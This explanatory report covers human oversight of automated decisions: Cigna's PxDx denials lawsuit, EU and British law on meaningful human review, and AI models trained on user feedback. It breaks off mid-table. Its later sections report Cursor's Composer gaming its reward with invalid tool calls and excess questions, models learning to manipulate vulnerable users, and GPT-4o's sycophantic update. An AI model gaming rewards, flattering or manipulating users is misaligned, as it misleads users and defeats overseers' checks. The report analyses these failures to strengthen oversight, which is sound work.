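| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Proceeds for two | State law requires a licensed clinician to make such denials |

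At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible and doesn't rule on their merits, as Courthouse News explains. Drozd therefore assumed the 1.2-second figure was correct without finding that it was. He wrote that, on that assumption, doctors allegedly could not "even provide oversight for the algorithm".

Cigna argued that it met the plans' promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It has yet to be decided at trial whether Cigna's doctors did no more than push a button.

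Cigna won on one factual question. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd concluded that PxDx had not reviewed those three patients' claims. The letters served the same purpose as the field in Claude Code's logs that shows whether a person or a rule approved an action.

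The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The filing lists only two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify the class, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are sharing evidence between the two cases.

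### What an average review time can prove

If the 1.2-second figure is right, it limits how many claims the doctors could have read properly. If a proper review takes at least t seconds and the average review takes m seconds, the share of claims that received a proper review can't be more than m ÷ t. A larger share would have taken more than the total time spent on all the claims.

| Shortest proper review | Largest possible share reviewed | Out of 300,000 claims |
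|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

At least 88% of the claims didn't get a review, even on a generous view of what counts as one. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is not enough to read the procedure, the diagnosis and the coverage policy.

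The average doesn't show that doctors treated every claim alike. If they read 1,000 claims for five minutes each and approved the other 299,000 denials at the former doctor's pace of 50 in ten seconds, the average would also be 1.2 seconds. The average therefore doesn't prove that any particular patient's claim went unread.

A tiny average review time is much stronger evidence about how doctors reviewed claims than a reasonable one. A doctor who reads 100 claims for three minutes each has the same average as one who reads ten for half an hour each and clicks through the rest. The second doctor's median would be close to zero, which would reveal the difference. But the median, like Meta's Eyeball Time, can't show whether a doctor was paying attention.

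Batch signing also makes review times hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor opens a batch of 50 claims, looks at the list for one minute and signs. Software that divides the minute among the claims records 1.2 seconds for each, while software that records the time from opening to signing shows 60 seconds for each, which makes the same behaviour look 50 times as careful. An insurer should therefore log the size of each batch and whether the doctor opened each patient's file. The file record is more direct evidence, because a doctor who never opened a file can't have used what was in it.

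Recording review time doesn't ensure that managers use it to protect patients. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, said that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Day found errors in the files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. The minutes she spent finding that mistake counted against her on a measure of speed. Her account is one former employee's side of a dispute, and it concerns a different kind of review from PxDx.

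### Appeals as an outcome measure

Unlike review times, successful appeals seem to provide a later check on whether a decision was right. Critics of PxDx have alleged that 80% of appealed denials are reversed. Neither ProPublica's investigation nor the 2025 ruling contains that figure, so it is safer to ask what it would prove if it were true.

Few patients appeal. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. Federal data reported by PBS News Hour suggest that the general rate is even lower, with customers appealing about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials and won 80% of the time, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, or 4%. The other 285,000 would remain untested, so even if every appeal decision were correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to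 99%.

Two invented insurers show how little the reversal rate narrows this range:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Wrong denials | 30,000 (10%) | 180,000 (60%) |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong denials never appealed | 18,000 | 168,000 |

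At Insurer A, 40% of wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with under 7% at Insurer B. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a large bill or, like van Terheyden, the knowledge to argue. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the PxDx list concentrated on tests costing a few hundred dollars, and that the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless. Cigna's lawyers say its doctors overturn denials when patients supply information that establishes medical necessity. If that information was missing from the original claim, a careful reviewer might have denied the claim too. If it was already in a file that nobody opened, the reversal is evidence of poor review. An insurer should record which happened.

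A count of internal appeals can also miss wrong denials. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed, so his denial would have counted as correct until the outside doctor overturned it. An insurer could also improve its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. Investigators should take a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and have independent doctors review the full files. A sample of 400 claims would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 67 hours, less than the 100 hours Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on the 300,000 denials.

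### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd held that this rule regulates insurance, so ERISA doesn't expressly block the patients' claim based on it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires the clinician who decides to consider the patient's own circumstances. Because the law covers "other software tools", an insurer can't avoid it by showing that its system isn't AI.

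Other states have followed with different wording. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Arizona's rule most directly addresses the complaint about PxDx, since a doctor who signs 50 denials at once is hardly reviewing each one. But state insurance laws generally don't cover plans that employers fund themselves, so many workers get no protection from them.

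None of these three laws requires insurers to record how long the clinician spent reviewing a claim. California lets regulators inspect the software, but an inspection of PxDx's lists would show which claims it sends to doctors, not what the doctors do with them. To test compliance, a regulator would need the time of each decision, the batch size, the files opened and the share of proposed denials that doctors rejected.

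## European and British rules on human review

European law comes closer than these American statutes to requiring such records. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for AI systems used in sensitive decisions such as lending and hiring. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart already treat a rubber-stamped decision much like one that no person reviewed. A company may therefore need telemetry to prove that its staff really review decisions. But this telemetry is also personal data about the staff, which limits how the company can collect and use it.

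### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its main duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or evaluate workers' performance. Four articles bear on human review:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
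|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
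| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including data from deployers |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name, but it requires only that reviewers can remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's flying experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still tended to follow it.

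Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require a credit-scoring system to log how long a loan officer looked at an application or which documents they opened. It sets more specific logging rules only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

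These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before the original date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems in listed fields such as credit and employment
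- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. As of December 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require a lender to keep logs of its credit-scoring system or oversee it in a particular way.

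### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. EU data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

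A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". Guidelines the authorities first adopted in 2017 say that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as oversight.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

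The ruling makes lenders' records important to credit agencies too. If a lender's staff regularly examine other evidence and approve loans despite low scores, the agency has a better argument that its score didn't decide the outcome. The court didn't say what percentage of a lender's decisions must match the scores for the lender to be drawing strongly on them.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the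 case doesn't settle how much human review would have been enough.

A company can also use AI earlier in the process. In 2024 the Dutch authority advised the government that software needs no specific legal basis to select cases for further enquiries, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house. One of its conditions is that any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human review.

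### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, such as credit scoring.

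The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can generally automate its decisions if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If a lender falsely claims that a human reviewed a decision, the decision itself may be prohibited in the EU, while in Britain the lender's main problem will often be that it failed to provide the required safeguards.

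The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than for ordinary companies, which have to show that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. An intelligence service's decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a reviewer could have rejected a recommendation but never looked at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated.

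The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO had already advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendations, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

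The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, published with its findings on automated recruitment, reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise, because hiring managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring ones.

The ICO gives the example of a manager who sees job candidates scored red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and the green candidates received proper attention. It expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or to apply the legal safeguards.

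### The records regulators suggest

The most practical advice comes from the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft that the authority put out for consultation. It suggests several ways to check whether reviewers have real influence:

- Record how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, as a starting point for investigation.
- Introduce misleading data or wrong results and see whether reviewers notice. The authority calls this mystery shopping; it is a seeded test.
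- Have reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm, or before they see its result, and compare the answers.
- Track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention.

The authority also recommends asking how many cases reviewers handle a day and whether they have a quota. It doesn't set a minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. Training records are also relevant, since the draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

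None of these measures helps if staff are afraid to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so effectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Dutch authority adds that the advisers' handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer told them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers rarely made corrections.

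### A lender whose staff confirm 99% of recommendations

Suppose an AI system assesses 10,000 loan applications a month, recommending approval for 8,000 and refusal for 2,000. Staff confirm 9,900 of the recommendations, or 99%. The 100 changes could be distributed in very different ways:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals changed to refusals | 98 | 20 |
| Refusals changed to approvals | 2 | 80 |
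| Recommendations confirmed | 99% | 99% |
| Recommended refusals confirmed | 99.9% | 96% |

At Lender B, staff overturn one in 25 recommended refusals, while at Lender A they overturn one in 1,000. B therefore has better evidence that a person can change the result for an applicant whom the system would refuse. A's staff may be rubber-stamping refusals while they look for risky loans among the approvals, much like the ICO's hiring manager. But A's system might also simply be more accurate. Both lenders need further evidence, and some records are much more useful than others:

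| Record | Support for a claim of real review |
|---|---|
| 99% confirmation rate | None by itself |
| A name and a click for every decision | Little; it proves only that a person took part |
| A policy that staff must review every case | Little, unless other records show that they follow it |
| Average review time | A very short time can disprove the claim, but a long one can't prove it |
| Documents opened and questions put to applicants | Good; staff looked beyond the score |
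| Written reasons | Good if they concern the individual applicant, little if staff paste in the same sentence |
| Overturned refusals, with independent checks of a sample | Strong, if the changes were justified |
| Seeded tests and decisions made before seeing the recommendation | Strong evidence about reviewers' habits, but not about any one applicant |

The lender should also compare the workload with the available time. If three reviewers each have 120 hours a month for this work, they have an average of 130 seconds per application. If a proper check of a recommended refusal takes ten minutes, the 2,000 refusals would take 333 of the 360 hours, leaving 12 seconds for each recommended approval. The lender could plausibly claim to review the refusals, but not every application. It might do better to treat the approvals as automated decisions and meet the legal conditions for those.

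For a seeded test, the lender could plant invented applications that the system appears to have refused because of an obvious mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point in the applicant's income. Catching most of these mistakes would be good evidence that reviewers often examine the figures.

Comparing the decisions staff make before and after seeing the system's recommendation can show how much it sways them. Suppose Lender A's staff assess 200 applications without knowing that the system would refuse them, and approve 20, or 10%. In ordinary work, when they see the recommendation, they overturn only 0.1% of refusals. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since the system may have found something they overlooked. But a hundredfold difference strongly suggests that the recommendation usually decides the outcome.

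The lender can't settle this with repayment data alone. It sees which approved borrowers fail to repay, but never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Complaints fill only part of this gap, as with Cigna's denials, so the lender should also have independent reviewers check a random sample of refusals.

### Reviewers are employees too

A log that links a decision time or a catch rate to a particular reviewer is personal data about that reviewer. Replacing the name with a code doesn't change this if the company can still link the code to the person. The GDPR and its British version therefore protect the reviewer as well as the loan applicant.

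The lender needs a legal basis for collecting the data. Consent rarely works, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Companies more often rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the effect on staff. They may collect only what they need for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. A lender that collects timings to check the quality of review can't simply start using them to set bonuses. Logging which documents a reviewer opened is easier to justify than recording the screen all day.

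Staff must know what the company collects, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The lender can still use seeded tests, because it can tell staff that it plants test cases without revealing which ones. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to employees, the lender must also assess the effect on them before the monitoring starts.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he knew in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or whether less intrusive methods were available. Private messages are more sensitive than approval times, but both questions are relevant to any employer that monitors staff. The European Convention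 on Human Rights, on which the judgment is based, also binds Britain.

Article 22 would apply again if discipline were automated. If software suspended every reviewer whose catch rate fell below 60%, the reviewers would be in much the same position as Uber's drivers. An AI system that evaluates their performance would also be high-risk under the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. A dashboard that only calculates averages by fixed rules probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but data protection law still covers it.

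In many EU countries the company must also deal with a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them:

- **Germany:** The works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.
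- **Netherlands:** The employer needs the works council's consent to introduce rules on systems suited to monitoring staff, or a court's permission instead.
- **France:** The employer must inform and consult the staff committee before deciding to introduce such monitoring, but doesn't need its agreement.

Britain has no general equivalent of the German and Dutch rights, though employers may have to consult staff or unions under other rules or agreements.

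Whether the German right applies can depend on whether the employer has access to logs. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts, so the employer couldn't see when or how they used it. That reasoning would not apply to a company system that lets the employer see each reviewer's approvals. Works councils also can't waive employees' data protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general requirements.

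The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to challenge an algorithm, as happened in Poland. Reporting results only for groups, as Young proposes for AI adoption, reduces this risk. But a group average can't show that anyone properly considered a particular applicant. A sensible compromise is to keep a detailed record of each case for complaints and audits, restrict who can open it, and give managers only team-level figures. The company should also promise not to penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the system in good faith.

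### What the rules leave undefined

Neither the AI Act nor the data protection laws set a minimum review time, a maximum approval rate or a required catch rate. This is partly sensible, because a fixed threshold would tempt companies to game it, as Goodhart's law predicts. But without a benchmark, a lender can't be sure in advance that a regulator will accept its evidence.

Official guidance offers only limited certainty. The final Dutch guidance dates from July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. During the consultation, organisations asked whether it would be binding or advisory, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports. The EDPS (2026) states that its checklist on human intervention is not a formal compliance test. In Britain,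 the ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. The British government can also define by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

AI agents make the question harder because a person may approve a plan once and leave the agent to make hundreds of decisions. In recruitment, the ICO says that people who help design a scoring model aren't meaningfully involved in the later decisions, because they do that work long before anyone applies for a job. A manager who approves an agent's general instructions for handling loan applications seems to be in the same position. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO invited evidence on agents, including on logging, until 20 November 2026 and will use it to prepare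 a statutory code.

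## Cursor and ChatGPT: user feedback that trains the model

When a lender's employee confirms a refusal without reading the application, the mistake affects one applicant. If the lender also trains its AI system on employees' decisions, the system learns from that decision to recommend similar refusals. Cursor and OpenAI have both described what can go wrong when users' reactions train a model. Cursor makes a programming tool whose models learn from what developers accept, and OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training in 2025.

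### From reading a log to retraining a model

Companies can choose how much of the work of improving their AI systems to automate. With the least automation, people read the records and decide on each change, like the analyst who found that the accounts agent was taking credit amounts from the wrong column.

With more automation, software adjusts the threshold for review. It might let credits below €20 through without review and raise that limit by €5 after every month in which supervisors approved at least 98% of the credits they saw. The agent itself doesn't change. A manager can look up the limit and lower it, but if supervisors approve credits without checking them, the limit will keep rising until someone lowers it. Meta's risk limits for RADAR are also thresholds, but people set them.

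In the most automated setup, approval becomes a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. Software retrains the model to be more likely to make proposals like the approved ones and less likely to make proposals like the rejected ones. Training can change anything about the proposals, from the amounts to the wording, and no single setting shows a manager what the model has learned.

Code completion offers an example of each kind of automation. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's researchers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Software that raised or lowered that cutoff to reach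 a target acceptance rate would be adjusting a threshold. Cursor wanted the model to learn when to show nothing, so it used acceptance as the reward in training.

### How Cursor's Tab learns from acceptances

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. The research described here appeared under the old name. Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts the developer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

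Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, which makes showing nothing the better choice. Cursor can choose a different cut-off, t, by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and Tab's ability to jump to other places in the code.

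To train Tab, Cursor varies its suggestions somewhat at random, records which ones developers accept, and adjusts the model to make rewarded choices more likely. Each adjustment requires reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting enough data for the next adjustment takes an hour and a half to two hours.

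The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. With an invented starting rate of 30%, the result would look like this:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
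| Suggestions accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Suggestions rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward (simplified version) | 50 | 106 |

The reward more than doubles, although developers accept only three more suggestions. Nearly all of the gain comes from showing them 213 fewer unwanted suggestions. As with GitHub's next edit suggestions, fewer interruptions are a benefit but not evidence of better code. Cursor doesn't specify whether the 28% increase is relative or in percentage points. If it meant percentage points, the acceptance rate in this example would reach 58% and developers would accept about 50% more suggestions.

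The formula uses the chance that a developer accepts a suggestion and ignores whether the suggestion is correct. A plausible mistake that 60% of developers accept gets an average reward of 0.35, while a correct but unfamiliar solution that 20% accept gets -0.05. Training would therefore teach Tab to show the mistake and withhold the solution. Rewarding the text that developers keep, as GitHub does, partly corrects this.

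In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud eventually kept. Their software records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the developer moves on, the software treats the code now between those two parts as the correct completion, and a second language model trims it to the length of one suggestion. When a developer rejects a suggestion, the model can therefore learn from what they wrote instead.

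The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues assume that developers correct flawed suggestions because they are responsible for the result. If they do, a correction contains much more information than a rejection. But when a developer overlooks a bug, the method records the buggy code as the right answer, and no one can detect this from the acceptance rate.

### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

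Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer very realistically but not a user, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if its scores haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

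In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor measured three changes:

| Measure | Change | A less welcome explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% | Users read the edits less closely |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Dissatisfied users give up without complaining |
| Response latency | −10.3% | The agent does less checking before it answers |

Cursor doesn't report the starting values, the number of users or the margins of error. The less welcome explanations are only possibilities, and it is encouraging that all three measures improved, but none of them directly measures whether the code works. Cursor's current product page, *Composer*, lists Composer 2.5 as the latest version, so the figures describe an older model.

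The short cycle also limits what can go into the reward. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of an edit, but a bug may take a week to appear. By then Cursor could have released 33 newer versions. Tests before release can catch some of these bugs, but only the kinds they cover. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

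### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software originally excluded any example with an invalid tool call from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

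Suppose a success has a reward of 1, a failure has a reward of −1, and leaving an example out works roughly like a reward of 0. If the agent has a 30% chance of success on a task, trying has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. A broken call is left out and gets 0, so it scores better than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%, even though it does nothing for the user. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A company can make the same mistake in a report by leaving abandoned tasks out of its approval rate. The rate will then rise when the agent abandons more of the difficult tasks.

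The second case was subtler because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. A good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it costly to ask too often, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. An invented example shows how this could look like progress:

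| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent asks a question instead of editing | 100 | 400 |
| Agent edits the code | 900 | 600 |
| Edits that users keep | 630 | 480 |
| Share of edits kept | 70% | 80% |

The share of edits that users keep rises by ten points, but users end up with 150 fewer useful edits. Cursor discovered the problem because its staff also monitored how often Composer edited code. When they saw that rate falling, they changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls, though monitoring the number of invalid calls would have revealed them.

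GitHub had a similar problem when its completion model learned to pad suggestions with comments. In both companies, people had to look at something other than the reward to find the fault. Automated optimisation therefore increases the need for people to monitor the system, even though they are no longer involved in each change.

### Errors that users don't notice

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the benchmark to reveal the cheating. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so Jackson and colleagues regard each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them fix the training system. But they accept that the risk of hacking is greater with real users, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to the reward calculation.

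The argument is convincing for faults that get in users' way, because a developer will notice if the agent never finishes a task or keeps asking questions. It is weaker for security holes, because a user may keep and even praise insecure code that runs perfectly. Cursor says the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, but a reward based on users' reactions can reflect only what they noticed.

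Suppose Cursor compares two versions of an agent, each of which makes 1,000 edits, and users reject only the faults they notice:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 100 | 120 |
| Share of faults that users notice | 80% | 25% |
| Edits rejected | 80 | 30 |
| Edits kept | 920 | 970 |
| Faulty edits kept | 20 | 90 |

Version 2 earns the higher reward even though it makes more mistakes and leaves more than four times as many in the code. The users have all behaved reasonably, and nobody has filed anything like a bug report. Training that repeatedly chose versions by this reward would favour mistakes that are hard to see.

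*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tests what happens when users can't see the result. Small language models acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and another AI model played the customers. Every night for 30 days, the software retrained each agent on the day's conversations that a separate model had judged successful from the customer's reactions. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they couldn't check whether the agent had actually changed a booking or an order.

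Customers often thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent failed to do so, and the customer replied that everything was perfect. The judging model correctly classified the reply as gratitude and added the conversation to the training data. Only 47 of the 232 conversations used to train the larger agents had succeeded, so about 80% of their training examples were failures.

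The agents that learned from customers' reactions fell from 23% to 4% on a separate set of tasks. Agents that learned only from conversations with a verified success also declined, from 23% to 13%, because most of their lessons came from airline tasks and they got worse at other work. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. On the airline tasks, the agents that learned from customers' reactions scored 2% and those that learned from verified successes scored 35%, a much clearer difference.

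Kongsilp also ran a shopping experiment in which the simulated user did know whether the purchase was right. An early version of the judging model counted polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" as approval, and three of its five agents soon stopped buying anything. A stricter version learned only from clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of its five agents stayed close to those trained on true outcomes, but they too had lost most of their gains by day 60, and the reasons remain unclear.

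The models were very small, the users were simulated, and the models learned by copying accepted attempts, whereas Composer learns from rewards and penalties. Composer's users can also run the code and see many faults for themselves, so the results don't predict what will happen to Composer. They still show that sincere feedback from users isn't always enough to expose failure. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only if the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions.

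A model may also learn which users are easy to satisfy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average results would barely show this, and an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

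### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, some of whom relied on it for very personal advice.

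OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

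The weight of each signal matters because training follows the combined score. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
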